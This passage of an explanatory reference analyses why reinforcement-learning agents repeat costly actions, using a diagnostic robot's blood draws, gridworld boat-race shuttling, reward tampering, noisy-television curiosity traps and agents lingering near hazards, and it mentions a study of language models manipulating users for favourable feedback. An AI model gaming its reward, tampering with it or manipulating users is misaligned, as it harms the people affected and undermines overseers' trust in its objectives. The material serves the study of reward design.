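# Why information-seeking agents repeat costly actions, and how reward design can prevent it

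## What kind of agent is this about, and which costs does it ignore?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for building agents, which are programs or machines that take a series of actions and adjust their behaviour to collect as much as possible of a number called the reward. A designer writes the reward by hand or fits it to human judgements. It usually matches what the designer wants only imperfectly, so an agent that maximises it can do things nobody asked for, such as repeating an action long after its harm has exceeded its benefit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that economists study a similar difficulty called the principal–agent problem, in which one party sets the incentives for another whose actions it can only partly observe.

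Suppose a robot must diagnose a patient who is ill with probability 1/2. It can draw blood repeatedly, and it can stop at any point and announce a diagnosis. Each draw gives the right result 80% of the time, and errors are independent across draws. A correct diagnosis is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each draw harms the patient by 0.1. Guessing without drawing blood is worth 0.5 on average, while drawing once and following the result is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Five draws do 0.5 of harm, so even a diagnosis that was certain to be right would then be worth only 0.5, the same as guessing.

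Three designers could give this robot three different rewards.

An information robot earns reward for every bit of uncertainty that a blood draw removes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) mentions reducing uncertainty as a way to choose the next question in active learning, where a program chooses its own questions in order to learn an unknown function. On average, each further draw removes some uncertainty (the first removes about 0.28 bits), and the robot loses no reward for the blood it takes. The rewards shrink, and on average they cannot add up to more than the one bit of uncertainty the robot started with. But the robot keeps drawing blood because even a tiny reward is better than none.

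Suppose a confirmation robot receives a reward of 1 whenever the patient's file enters the state "diagnosis confirmed", for example when the robot becomes at least 90% sure. Two more results on one side than on the other bring it to 94%. A contrary result then lowers its confidence to 80% and reopens the file, and one more agreeing result confirms the diagnosis again and earns another reward of 1. The robot therefore has a reason to keep testing a patient whose condition it already knows fairly well. Such rewards are ordinary. Murphy describes a class of tasks that give a reward of 1 exactly when the agent has reached a goal state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves a related result for a world of three states. If the goal is valuable but the agent can seldom return to it, even a slight tendency to reward a costly intermediate state for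 its usefulness makes the best-scoring policy stay in that state forever.

A net-benefit robot earns 1 for a correct diagnosis and loses 0.1 for each draw. With these numbers, it draws once, bases its diagnosis on the result and stops.

The information robot and the confirmation robot are both rewarded for a means to the diagnosis rather than for the diagnosis itself. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) contrasts reward-maximising agents with communication engineering. An engineer designing a channel wants it to carry as many bits per second as possible. For an agent that maximises reward, bits are useful only for the reward they lead to, and the designer has to weigh the cost of each bit.

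### Terms and symbols

The state *s* is the situation at one step, here whether the patient is ill and whether the file is open. An action *a* is something the agent can do at that step, such as drawing blood or announcing a diagnosis. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The reward *r* is the number the agent receives after an action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step until the agent receives it. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86.

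The robot cannot see whether the patient is ill, so it acts on a belief state *b*, its probabilities over what it does not know, given everything it has observed. In this example one number is enough, the probability of illness. It starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after one positive result and to about 0.94 after two. A policy for such a problem maps belief states to actions, which is how *Restricted Value Iteration* (2011) defines it. Entropy *H* measures the uncertainty in a belief state, in bits. For a single yes-or-no question it is

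*H*(*b*) = −*b* log₂ *b* − (1 − *b*) log₂(1 − *b*),

which equals 1 at *b* = 0.5 and falls to 0 as *b* approaches 0 or 1. Lu and colleagues read it as the expected number of bits needed to identify the answer.

A draw changes *b* and hurts the patient, but it does not change whether the patient is ill. The information robot's reward depends only on *b*, which is not affected by the hurt.

Write *B* for the benefit of the final diagnosis (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and *c*(*a*) for the cost of an action (0.1 for a draw, 0 for an announcement). The true objective, meaning what the designer wants maximised with all costs counted, is

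*U*(π) = E[ *B* − Σₜ *c*(*a*ₜ) ],

where E is the average over everything that chance decides under the policy π, and the sum runs over all the actions the agent takes. The proxy objective is the reward that the agent in fact maximises. In its simplest faulty form it is the same expression without the costs:

*Û*(π) = E[ *B* ].

After one draw, *Û* is 0.8 and *U* is 0.7. If the robot instead announces the diagnosis that the majority of ten draws supports, guessing when there is a tie, *Û* rises to 0.98 and *U* falls to −0.02.

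Neither formula includes discounting, which would matter little over a few steps. A discount factor below 1 would also be a poor substitute for *c*, because it shrinks later rewards by the same factor whether the robot spends a step drawing blood or standing idle.

### Two separate faults

The proxy *Û* has one fault, an omitted cost. The harm of a draw counts in the true objective but is missing from the reward. The confirmation robot has the same fault, and its designer has also replaced *B*, which the robot can earn only once, with a reward it can collect repeatedly. The information robot is somewhere between the two, because its reward recurs but shrinks.

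Two toy environments show that either fault can occur without the other. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small grid games with two scores. The agent receives one score as its reward, which serves as the proxy objective. The other score is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers wanted, so it serves as the true objective.

In Leike and colleagues' boat race, the agent should sail clockwise round a track. It receives a reward of 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, and a hidden score measures its net progress round the track. An agent that shuttles back and forth over a single arrow tile earns as much reward as one that races, but makes no net progress. By default, the agent also receives a penalty of 1 at every time step, but this doesn't remove the incentive to shuttle, because each trip back and forth loses 2 and gains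 3. The shuttling damages nothing, and the fault lies entirely in a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly.

Their box-pushing game has the opposite defect. No repetition occurs, and the harm comes entirely from a missing penalty. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal cell, which ends the episode, so it can collect the reward only once. A box stands in the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box to a place from which it cannot push it back; a longer route keeps the move reversible. The hidden score subtracts 5 for a box against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner, while the visible reward subtracts nothing.

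Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each game with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to move back and forth over the arrow tile and to ignore where the box ended up, earning high visible rewards but poor hidden scores. Discarding the weakest runs is less of a problem here than it would be in a comparison of algorithms, because the question is what an agent does once it has learned to maximise its reward. The results can't be used to estimate how often either fault occurs in practice, because the designers built both faults into the games on purpose.

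*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) made a similar distinction before these games existed. It named negative side effects and reward hacking as two broad mechanisms that produce wrong objectives. For example, an office cleaning robot might disturb its surroundings while it cleans, or it might game its reward. Negative side effects are omitted costs. Reward hacking includes collecting the same reward repeatedly, but it also covers other loopholes.

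Designers often leave a cost out of the reward because it is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about many attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the agent's reward. Its example is a system that recommends content: advertising revenue is easy to count, the quality and diversity of what users see take effort and money to assess, and the well-being of the community is extremely hard to measure. The blood-draw robot's designer could easily be in the same position, with test results recorded as numbers and no record of the patient's pain. Some designs do penalize requests for information. For example, the doorman robot in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) loses 1 unit of reward each time it asks a guest for identification.

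### Behaviour that looks similar

Repeating a noisy measurement is often the right thing to do. If each draw did 0.01 of harm instead of 0.1, three draws and a majority vote would be worth 0.866, compared with 0.79 for a single draw. At the original 0.1, the same three draws are worth 0.596, compared with 0.7 for a single draw. The robot draws three times in both cases, so counting repeated actions cannot show that the reward is faulty unless we also know how much harm each action does.

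An agent may also repeat itself because its learning has failed. In another of their games, Leike and colleagues trained agents to walk round a lake of lava, then shifted the lake's edge by one cell for the test. Some agents ran into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Average scores fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, in a game where reaching the goal pays 50. The visible reward and the hidden score are the same in this game, so the agents were doing badly even on the reward they were trained to maximise. An agent that is merely stuck can therefore be recognised by its low reward, since one with a faulty reward collects plenty. Better training can help a stuck agent, which would gain reward by getting free. But a faulty reward, as Leike and colleagues point out, gives the agent no incentive to correct it, and a more capable learner will only exploit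 it more reliably.

Reward tampering is a separate problem. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, meaning the code that computes it, the feedback that trains it or the information that goes into it. They exclude gaming a reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction, in which gaming means exploiting a misspecified reward and tampering means interfering with its computation. The confirmation robot would be tampering if it overwrote the file to read "confirmed", and it would then need no blood. As described above, it doesn't alter the file system. It obtains real results from real blood and collects the reward its designer wrote.

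To an observer, tampering can look much like repeating a costly test. Everitt and colleagues cite experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep. Researchers also don't always draw the line between tampering and gaming in the same place. In one of the grid games, the agent can put a bucket over its head, after which every tomato plant looks watered. Leike and colleagues class this as gaming, though it fits Everitt and colleagues' description of tampering with the information that the reward function receives. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies language models that manipulate users into giving favourable feedback. An appendix classes this behaviour as gaming, because the models exploit the users' feedback as they find it, but adds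 that the mathematics would also allow it to be described as tampering.

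## When does paying for information make an agent repeat a test?

The information robot keeps drawing blood because it expects a reward from every draw. The total reward such an agent can collect depends on what it is trying to find out. If it is testing whether a patient is ill or well, it can gain at most one bit. If it is measuring a quantity that keeps changing, it gets new reward from every measurement. If it can scramble the quantity it is rewarded for knowing, it can keep collecting reward for as long as it has time.

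Lindley proposed the measure behind rewards of this kind in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He derived it from Claude Shannon's work on communication and applied it to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) credits him as the first to use information theory in this way in Bayesian statistics, where probabilities represent beliefs and new data revise them.

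### What a test is expected to reveal

Let *D* be the patient's condition and *R* the result of a draw. *H*(*D*) is the uncertainty before the draw, and *H*(*D* | *R*) is the uncertainty left afterwards, averaged over the results that might come up. The expected information gain is the difference:

*I*(*D*; *R*) = *H*(*D*) − *H*(*D* | *R*).

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between *D* and *R*, and Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, use the two names interchangeably. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the result and the condition are statistically independent. Before the first draw the robot has 1 bit of uncertainty. After it, the probability of illness is either 80% or 20%, which leaves 0.722 bits, so the expected gain is 0.278 bits. (The figures for the robot in this section are this reference's own calculations.)

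The gain is an average, and a single result can leave the robot less sure than before. Suppose the first result was positive. A second draw agrees with it 68% of the time, which lowers the uncertainty from 0.722 to 0.323 bits. It disagrees the other 32% of the time, which raises the uncertainty back to 1 bit. On average, the robot still gains 0.182 bits.

Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead scores a result by how far it moved the belief, whether or not the robot became more certain. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, gives an example in which a test result changes the probabilities of four possible diseases from 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The uncertainty stays at 1.75 bits because the same four numbers have changed places, but the relative entropy is 5/8 of a bit. If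 the robot's second result contradicts its first, the robot loses 0.278 bits when scored by the reduction in uncertainty and earns 0.322 bits when scored by relative entropy. Averaged over all possible results, the two scores are always equal, and for the robot's second test both average 0.182 bits.

Neither score accounts for the value of the answer or the burden of the test. As Benish points out, the news that a patient with a 50–50 chance of survival has died contains as much information as the news that a tossed coin came up heads. Huan and colleagues report that Bernardo gave Lindley's measure a justification in decision theory in 1979. Bernardo treated the experimenter's decision as a choice of which probabilities to report, and scored the report by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome. That makes expected information gain the right objective for someone who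 only wants to report good probabilities, but it still leaves out the patient's pain.

### The chain rule

To find what two draws reveal together, start with the uncertainty before any draw and subtract what remains after both. Then subtract and add back the uncertainty that remains after the first:

*I*(*D*; *R*₁, *R*₂) = *H*(*D*) − *H*(*D* | *R*₁, *R*₂)

= [*H*(*D*) − *H*(*D* | *R*₁)] + [*H*(*D* | *R*₁) − *H*(*D* | *R*₁, *R*₂)]

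= *I*(*D*; *R*₁) + *I*(*D*; *R*₂ | *R*₁).

The last term is the information the second test adds for someone who already knows the first result. Benish calls it the average incremental information of the second test. The same step works for every later test, so the information gained from each test adds up to the information in all of them together.

The condition on earlier results matters because, as *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) proves, the gain from two experiments is not in general the sum of what each would yield alone. Each blood draw alone is worth 0.278 bits, but two together are worth 0.461 bits, not 0.556, because the second partly repeats the information from the first.

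Falls in uncertainty also add up to the total fall over a single run of results, if rises count as negative. Relative entropies do not add up this way, as both *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) and *Consistency tests in cosmology using relative entropy* (2018) note. If the robot sees one positive and then one negative result, its belief returns to 50%. Its uncertainty falls by 0.278 bits and then rises by the same amount, so the changes cancel. The relative entropies are 0.278 and 0.322 bits, so a robot rewarded for relative entropy receives a total reward of 0.6 bits even though its belief is back where it started.

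Rewarding an agent for information after each experiment, rather than once at the end, does not by itself make it repeat tests, as long as the unknown stays fixed. In *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, Cheng and Huan (2025) compare an agent that earns the relative entropy between its beliefs before and after each experiment with one that receives a single reward at the end, equal to the relative entropy between its first and last beliefs. They prove that the expected total reward is the same for both agents under any given rule for choosing experiments and stopping.

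### A patient who is either ill or well

The table shows the expected gain of each draw, the running total, and the true objective *U* if the robot stops after that draw and announces the likelier diagnosis.

| Draw | Expected gain (bits) | Total gain (bits) | True objective *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.594 | 0.596 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.691 | 0.496 |
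| 5 | 0.073 | 0.764 | 0.442 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.935 | −0.020 |

The total approaches 1 bit but never reaches it, because no finite number of draws makes the robot completely certain. A result that is right 80% of the time always shifts a belief that is short of certainty, so the expected gain of the next draw is always above zero, and a robot with no penalty for drawing never stops. The harm grows without limit as the robot keeps drawing, and a hundred draws do 10 units of harm for less than 1 bit of reward.

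The two objectives can differ greatly as early as the second draw. The robot earns 0.182 bits for that draw, but the result cannot improve the diagnosis. If it agrees with the first result, the robot announces what it would have announced anyway. If it disagrees, the robot has to guess. The diagnosis is right 80% of the time with or without the second draw, and the patient loses another 0.1 if the robot takes it.

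Cheng and Huan's simplest test has the same structure. A program estimates an unknown number from noisy measurements, and theory gives the best possible result. One, two, three and four measurements yield 2.203, 2.547, 2.749 and 2.892 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With no penalty for measuring, the best policy is to take as many measurements as the rules allow, and a neural network trained with a limit of three learned to take all three. Subtracting 0.25 for each measurement makes two the best number, and subtracting 0.5 makes it one. The measurements yield the same information in all of these cases, so the change in behaviour comes from the penalty.

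All this assumes that the errors of different draws are independent. Suppose instead that every sample goes through the same faulty analyser, which makes the same mistake each time. The second result is then a copy of the first, so *I*(*D*; *R*₂ | *R*₁) is zero and the robot gains nothing by drawing again, though it also loses nothing if draws are free. But the robot will expect no gain only if it knows about the fault. If it wrongly believes the errors are independent, it still expects 0.182 bits from the second draw and keeps going. After ten identical results, it puts the odds that it is right at about a million to one, when its real chance of being right is still 80%.

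Partial correlation has a milder effect. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, study repeated readings of a number whose errors follow a normal distribution. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then *n* readings are worth only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 1 that is a single reading. At ρ = 0.5 it stays below two, even for a million readings. When the correlation fades with the distance between readings, the agent can make up for it with more of them. In one of their examples, about 3 independent readings provide one nat, but it takes 8 when neighbouring errors have correlation 0.5 and 16 when they have correlation 0.75. An agent with free tests would simply take the extra readings.

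### A coin's bias

The amount of uncertainty an agent can remove is finite for a yes-or-no question but not for a number that can take any value in a range. Lu and colleagues' first example of an environment is a set of coins, each with an unknown probability of landing heads. Suppose an agent has one such coin and earns reward for learning its bias.

After many flips, the agent's belief about the bias is close to a normal distribution. For normal distributions Huan and colleagues give a simple formula, in which the information gain is half the logarithm of the variance before the observation divided by the variance after it. The variance of the belief shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, so the *n*th flip is worth about

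½ ln( *n* / (*n* − 1) ) ≈ 1 / (2*n*) nats.

For an agent that starts out considering every bias equally likely, this reference's own exact calculation gives 0.193 nats for the first flip, 0.042 for the tenth and 0.0049 for the hundredth. The approximation is poor at first but within 3% of the exact value by the hundredth flip.

The sum of 1/(2*n*) over many flips is about half the natural logarithm of the number of flips. It grows very slowly but has no upper limit. The agent has earned about 1.9 nats after 100 flips and 4.2 nats after 10,000. *Predictive Information* gives the general result that *N* observations of a model with *K* unknown parameters provide about (*K*/2) ln *N* nats of information about the model, and a coin has one such parameter.

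An agent with free flips never stops flipping, just like the robot with free blood draws. With a charge equivalent to 0.001 nats per flip, the charge would exceed the expected gain from the next flip after about 500 flips. *Predictability, complexity and learning* shows that the expected gain from one more observation falls to zero even while the total gain keeps growing, so any fixed charge eventually exceeds the expected gain from another flip.

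### A quantity that drifts

Suppose the agent monitors something that changes over time, such as a patient's blood sugar. In the simplest model, a random walk, the level changes at each step by a random amount with average zero and variance *q*. Each measurement has a random error with variance *r*. The agent knows *q* and *r* and earns reward for learning the current level. The formula for the gain comes from Huan and colleagues, and the rest of the derivation below was done for this reference.

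Let *P* be the variance of the agent's belief just before a measurement and *S* the variance just after. Combining a normal belief with a normal measurement gives

*S* = *P r* / (*P* + *r*).

The level then moves, which adds *q* to the variance, so the next measurement starts from *S* + *q*. After a while the agent settles into a cycle in which drift adds exactly as much variance as each measurement removes. Setting *P* = *S* + *q* and solving gives

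*P* = ½ ( *q* + √(*q*² + 4*qr*) ),

and the gain from each measurement is

½ log₂(*P* / *S*) = ½ log₂(1 + *P* / *r*) bits.

When *q* and *r* are both 1, the variance is 1.618 before each measurement and 0.618 after it, and the agent earns 0.69 bits every time, as much for the thousandth measurement as for the twentieth. Slower drift lowers the reward, but even with *q* = 0.01 the agent earns 0.07 bits per measurement indefinitely.

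The chain rule still holds, so the gains add up to the information about the level's whole path so far. Because that path gets longer at every step, there is always more to learn.

Charging for measurements also works differently here, because a charge can make the agent measure less often but can't make it stop for good. While the agent waits, the variance keeps growing, and eventually a measurement is worth more than any fixed charge. With *q* and *r* both 1, the agent would still measure at every step at a charge of 0.25 bits. At 0.5 bits, it does better to measure every second step, which leaves it about 0.22 bits per step after the charge, compared with 0.19 for measuring at every step. A larger charge would make it measure even less often. When measurements are free, an agent that measures only every tenth step earns 1.79 bits each time, while one that measures at all ten steps earns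 a total of 6.9 bits.

Frequent measurement can be useful. A diabetic patient may need a blood-sugar reading several times a day, and a designer who wants an up-to-date estimate should expect the agent to keep measuring. It becomes a problem when the agent earns reward for updating an estimate that nobody uses.

### An agent that creates its own uncertainty

A drifting level changes by itself, but in other cases the agent can cause the change. For example, an agent might have a pack of 52 cards in a known order, which it can either shuffle thoroughly or look through. There are 52! possible orders (about 8 × 10⁶⁷), so shuffling raises the agent's uncertainty from zero to log₂(52!), or about 225.6 bits. Looking through the pack brings it back to zero.

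If an agent earns one unit of reward for each bit by which its uncertainty falls, and loses nothing when its uncertainty rises, it can earn reward by repeatedly shuffling a pack of cards and looking at the order. Each round earns 225.6 units, so ten rounds earn 2,256, although the agent knew the order of the pack at the start and knows no more at the end. A medical robot with this reward could earn it by changing a patient's medication and then measuring the effect.

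If the agent also loses one unit of reward for each bit by which its uncertainty rises, it loses 225.6 units when it shuffles and earns 225.6 when it looks. The round then earns nothing overall, and any added penalty for shuffling makes it a loss. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove the property that makes this work in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, which studies language models that look up documents to answer questions. Over any sequence of belief states, the reductions in uncertainty, with increases counted as negative, sum to the initial uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. In their setting, a misleading document can raise the model's uncertainty, and they consider the resulting negative reward a useful penalty. The correct answer to a question stays fixed, whereas shuffling changes the order of the cards, but the same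 arithmetic applies if the designer's program updates the belief after each shuffle as well as each look. A later section gives the general theorem about rewards for changes of state.

Relative entropy can't do this because it is never negative, so it never subtracts from the agent's reward. Cheng and Huan's equivalence between rewarding each step and rewarding only at the end also fails when the pack is shuffled, because it depends on the unknown staying the same. Suppose the pack starts face down in an unknown order, and the agent looks at it ten times, with a shuffle before each new look. A single reward at the end, measured from the agent's first belief to its last, is 225.6 bits, while rewarding the relative entropy of each look gives a total of 2,256 bits.

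The pack of cards yields so much reward because the robot can cause the rise in uncertainty itself. Contrary blood results also raise uncertainty, so a robot that earned reward for falls in uncertainty without losing any for rises would earn more than the one bit in the table. But the robot can't produce a contrary result at will, and such results become rarer as the evidence builds up. By this reference's own calculation, the robot's expected total over an endless run of blood draws is 1.46 bits.

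Penalizing rises in uncertainty also removes most of the incentive to keep measuring the drifting level. In the steady cycle, the agent loses 0.69 bits to drift between measurements, and each measurement only restores that loss. Over a long run with a known end, an agent that measures at every step receives only 0.35 bits more in total than one that measures once, at the last step.

However, penalizing rises does not protect the patient from the information robot. The expected gains in the table are all positive even though they already count rises as losses. Penalizing rises stops an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly, but the robot still has no penalty for taking blood.

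### Learning the present state or learning a fixed law

A designer can also avoid endless rewards by changing what the agent is rewarded for learning. The drifting blood sugar level changes at every step, but its law of motion stays fixed. *Nesting Particle Filters for Experimental Design in Dynamical Systems* (2024) rewards learning about the law of motion. For a moving system with unknown fixed parameters, it splits the total information about those parameters into a reward for each time step. An agent that already knows how fast the blood sugar drifts and how noisy the meter is would get no reward for another measurement, while an agent rewarded for learning the present level would get its 0.69 bits.

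In the coin example, the bias is a law and the result of the latest flip is a state. An agent rewarded for learning the bias earns about 1/(2*n*) nats from the *n*th flip. An agent rewarded for learning each result earns a full bit from every flip of a fair coin, and it can keep flipping forever without learning anything about the coin.

A reward for learning a law fades more slowly when the law is more complicated. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* distinguishes cases in which the information that the past gives about the future levels off, grows as the logarithm of the number of observations, or grows faster, as a power of that number. *Predictive Information* predicts the faster growth when the data follow an arbitrary smooth curve that no fixed number of parameters can describe. Even then, the gain per observation shrinks towards zero, so a fixed penalty for each test eventually outweighs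 it.

The distinction depends on the law being fixed. If the coin wears down as the agent flips it, or the patient's illness can come and go, then the law is really a changing state, and the agent can again earn reward by repeating the test. The reward must also distinguish the two kinds of learning. A prediction-error bonus, which rewards an agent for observations it failed to predict, cannot do this for a fair coin, because the next flip is as hard to predict after a million flips as it was at the start.

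## Why do curiosity-driven agents return to noise and danger?

Designers have a good reason to reward prediction errors, even though a fair coin can earn an agent a bonus for them forever. In many tasks, the reward comes so rarely that an agent trying random actions never finds it. A pseudo-reward, which is added to the task's own reward to guide learning, can draw the agent towards unfamiliar places where the task's reward might be. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) argues that curiosity helps organisms make the discoveries they need when rewards are rare or deceptive.

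### How an agent earns reward for being wrong

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on a prediction-error bonus in 54 environments, most of them video games. At step *t* the agent sees an image *x*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ. One neural network, φ, turns each image into a shorter list of numbers called features. A second network, *f*, takes the current image and action and predicts the features of the next image. When the next image arrives, the agent's bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual features:

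*i*ₜ = ‖ *f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − φ(*x*ₜ₊₁) ‖².

Training then adjusts *f* to make this error smaller. In a corridor that always looks the same, the predictions soon become accurate and the bonus falls towards zero, so the agent earns a larger bonus by going somewhere new. This often works well. With one choice of features, agents that received no game reward scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games.

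Now suppose that pressing a button switches a television to a random channel. The best prediction *f* can make is the average of all the channels, and training cannot remove the remaining error. Squared error is a special case of a more general bonus, the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it saw. Burda and colleagues state that, even with a perfect model, the expected value of this bonus equals the entropy of the next observation.

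The same rule applies to the blood-draw robot. If it earns this logarithmic bonus for each test result, its expected reward for a draw has two parts:

*H*(*R*) = *I*(*D*; *R*) + *H*(*R* | *D*).

The first part is the information gain, which adds up to at most one bit over all the draws. The second is the uncertainty about the result for someone who already knows whether the patient is ill. If the test is wrong 20% of the time, this is 0.722 bits per draw. The robot earns 1 bit on average for the first draw, and still earns about 0.722 bits per draw when it is practically certain of the diagnosis. Over a hundred draws it earns about 73 bits, of which at most one is about the patient. A penalty of 0.5 bits per draw would keep the information robot from drawing at all, but this robot would continue forever.

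### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in their games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent starts in one room of a nine-room, three-dimensional maze and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. It can move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. The agent never found the goal with the task reward alone, but with the prediction-error bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

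The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower with both kinds of features they tried, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The comparison is small, since the paper's curves generally average three runs.

Changing the channel does no damage, but the agent wastes time because it can collect the same bonus repeatedly, as in the boat race. It also produces the randomness itself, like the agent that shuffled the cards.

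*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar trap in an ordinary game, Montezuma's Revenge. The player moves through rooms full of deadly obstacles, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. In the experiment, the controller sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent near the boundary between two rooms could not predict whether its next step would take it across. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Its final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

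### Dancing with skulls

The same paper's proposed remedy is random network distillation (RND). A prediction can be wrong because the agent has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training has failed to find the best model. Only the first is a sign of novelty, and RND tries to keep it while avoiding the next two. A randomly initialised network, which never changes, turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list from the same image. The agent's reward is the second network's error. The correct list depends only on the current image, so it no longer matters how hard that image was to foresee. Two familiar rooms earn little reward, even if the agent can't tell which of them comes next.

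The agent with this bonus averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and the best version often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. But Burda and colleagues report that once an agent has obtained all the game rewards it can reliably get, it often "keeps interacting with potentially dangerous objects". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Similar behaviour appeared in another game, Pitfall!. Burda and colleagues suggest that the behaviour "might be related" to dangerous states being hard to reach, and therefore rarer in the agent's past experience than safe ones. This explanation is plausible but untested. The observation comes from watching the agent play, and the paper gives no count of how often the behaviour occurred.

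The bonus did not penalize dying. The researchers let the agent's expected future bonus continue past a "game over" because they wanted it to value everything new it might find later, in any attempt. They argue that the real loss from a game over is the opportunity missed while replaying the beginning. The game's own reward did stop at a game over, which would normally give the agent a reason to stay alive. But by the time the jumping began, the agent had already collected the game rewards it could reliably get, so it probably had little left to lose. Dying could even bring a bonus, since several peaks in the researchers' plot of the bonus over one episode came when the agent lost a life.

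In their maze study, death is likewise just another change of scene, which the agent avoids only if it is boring. The agents did avoid dying, because it sent them back to a starting point they had seen many times. This deterrent depends on how the game restarts, since the same reward would encourage dying if it led to an unfamiliar room.

The RND bonus fades, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists among the method's serious drawbacks because the bonus stops guiding the agent once the second network has learned enough. Fading may not stop an agent from jumping over skulls, since even a small bonus can determine what the agent does when nothing else offers more. RND also divides the bonus by a running estimate of the variation in its returns to keep it on a consistent scale.

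RND shows why returning to noise and returning to danger need separate fixes. It removed much of the reward for unpredictable transitions but added no penalty for danger. The designers had no reason to penalise a jump over a skull, because nobody is hurt in a video game. An agent with the same bonus in a hospital would also lack that penalty.

### Four rewards, two screens

Suppose an agent can watch two screens, each of which shows a 0 or a 1 whenever the agent looks. The first shows pure noise, the flips of a coin that the agent knows is fair. The second always shows a 1, a pattern that the agent can learn. At first, the agent considers every possible frequency of 1s on the second screen equally likely. After seeing *n* ones in a row, it expects another with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

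The table gives the reward for the first, tenth and hundredth look at each screen. Prediction error is the squared difference between the digit and its predicted probability. The count bonus is 1/√*n* at the *n*th look. Burda and colleagues mention both this formula and 1/*n* as common choices. Learning progress is how much prediction error falls when the agent learns from that look. Information gain is the relative entropy between the agent's beliefs after the look and its beliefs before it.

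| Reward | Noise, looks 1, 10 and 100 | Pattern, looks 1, 10 and 100 | Decline on the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.0083, 0.0001 | about 1/*n*² |
| Visit count | 1, 0.32, 0.10 | 1, 0.32, 0.10 | 1/√*n* |
| Learning progress | 0, 0, 0 | 0.139, 0.0013, 0.000002 | about 2/*n*³ |
| Information gain (nats) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.193, 0.0044, 0.00005 | about 1/(2*n*²) |

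Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the units differ between rows. An agent that looks at the noise 10,000 times accumulates a total prediction error of 2,500, but it can never accumulate more than 0.65 from the pattern. An agent rewarded for prediction error soon stops watching the pattern, which it could learn from, and watches the noise instead.

The count bonus is the same for both screens. It fades so slowly that its total has no upper limit. After ten thousand looks, the total is about 199. In this example the agent counts looks at a screen. If it instead counted how often it had seen each image, a television showing static would produce a new image almost every time, and the bonus would hardly fade. Designers of agents that see images therefore often use pseudo-counts, which raise an image's count when the agent has already seen similar images.

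Learning progress and information gain are zero for the noise because the agent has nothing to learn from it. If the agent did not know that the coin was fair, it would receive a small reward at first while it found out. In practice, an agent must also estimate its own progress, and it can mistake a run of lucky predictions for learning.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that the choice of reward can permanently prevent an agent from learning the answer to a question. The agent faces a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, it must choose between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off the display. Play keeps the display running, with random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows, but the agent can never inspect the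 machine later.

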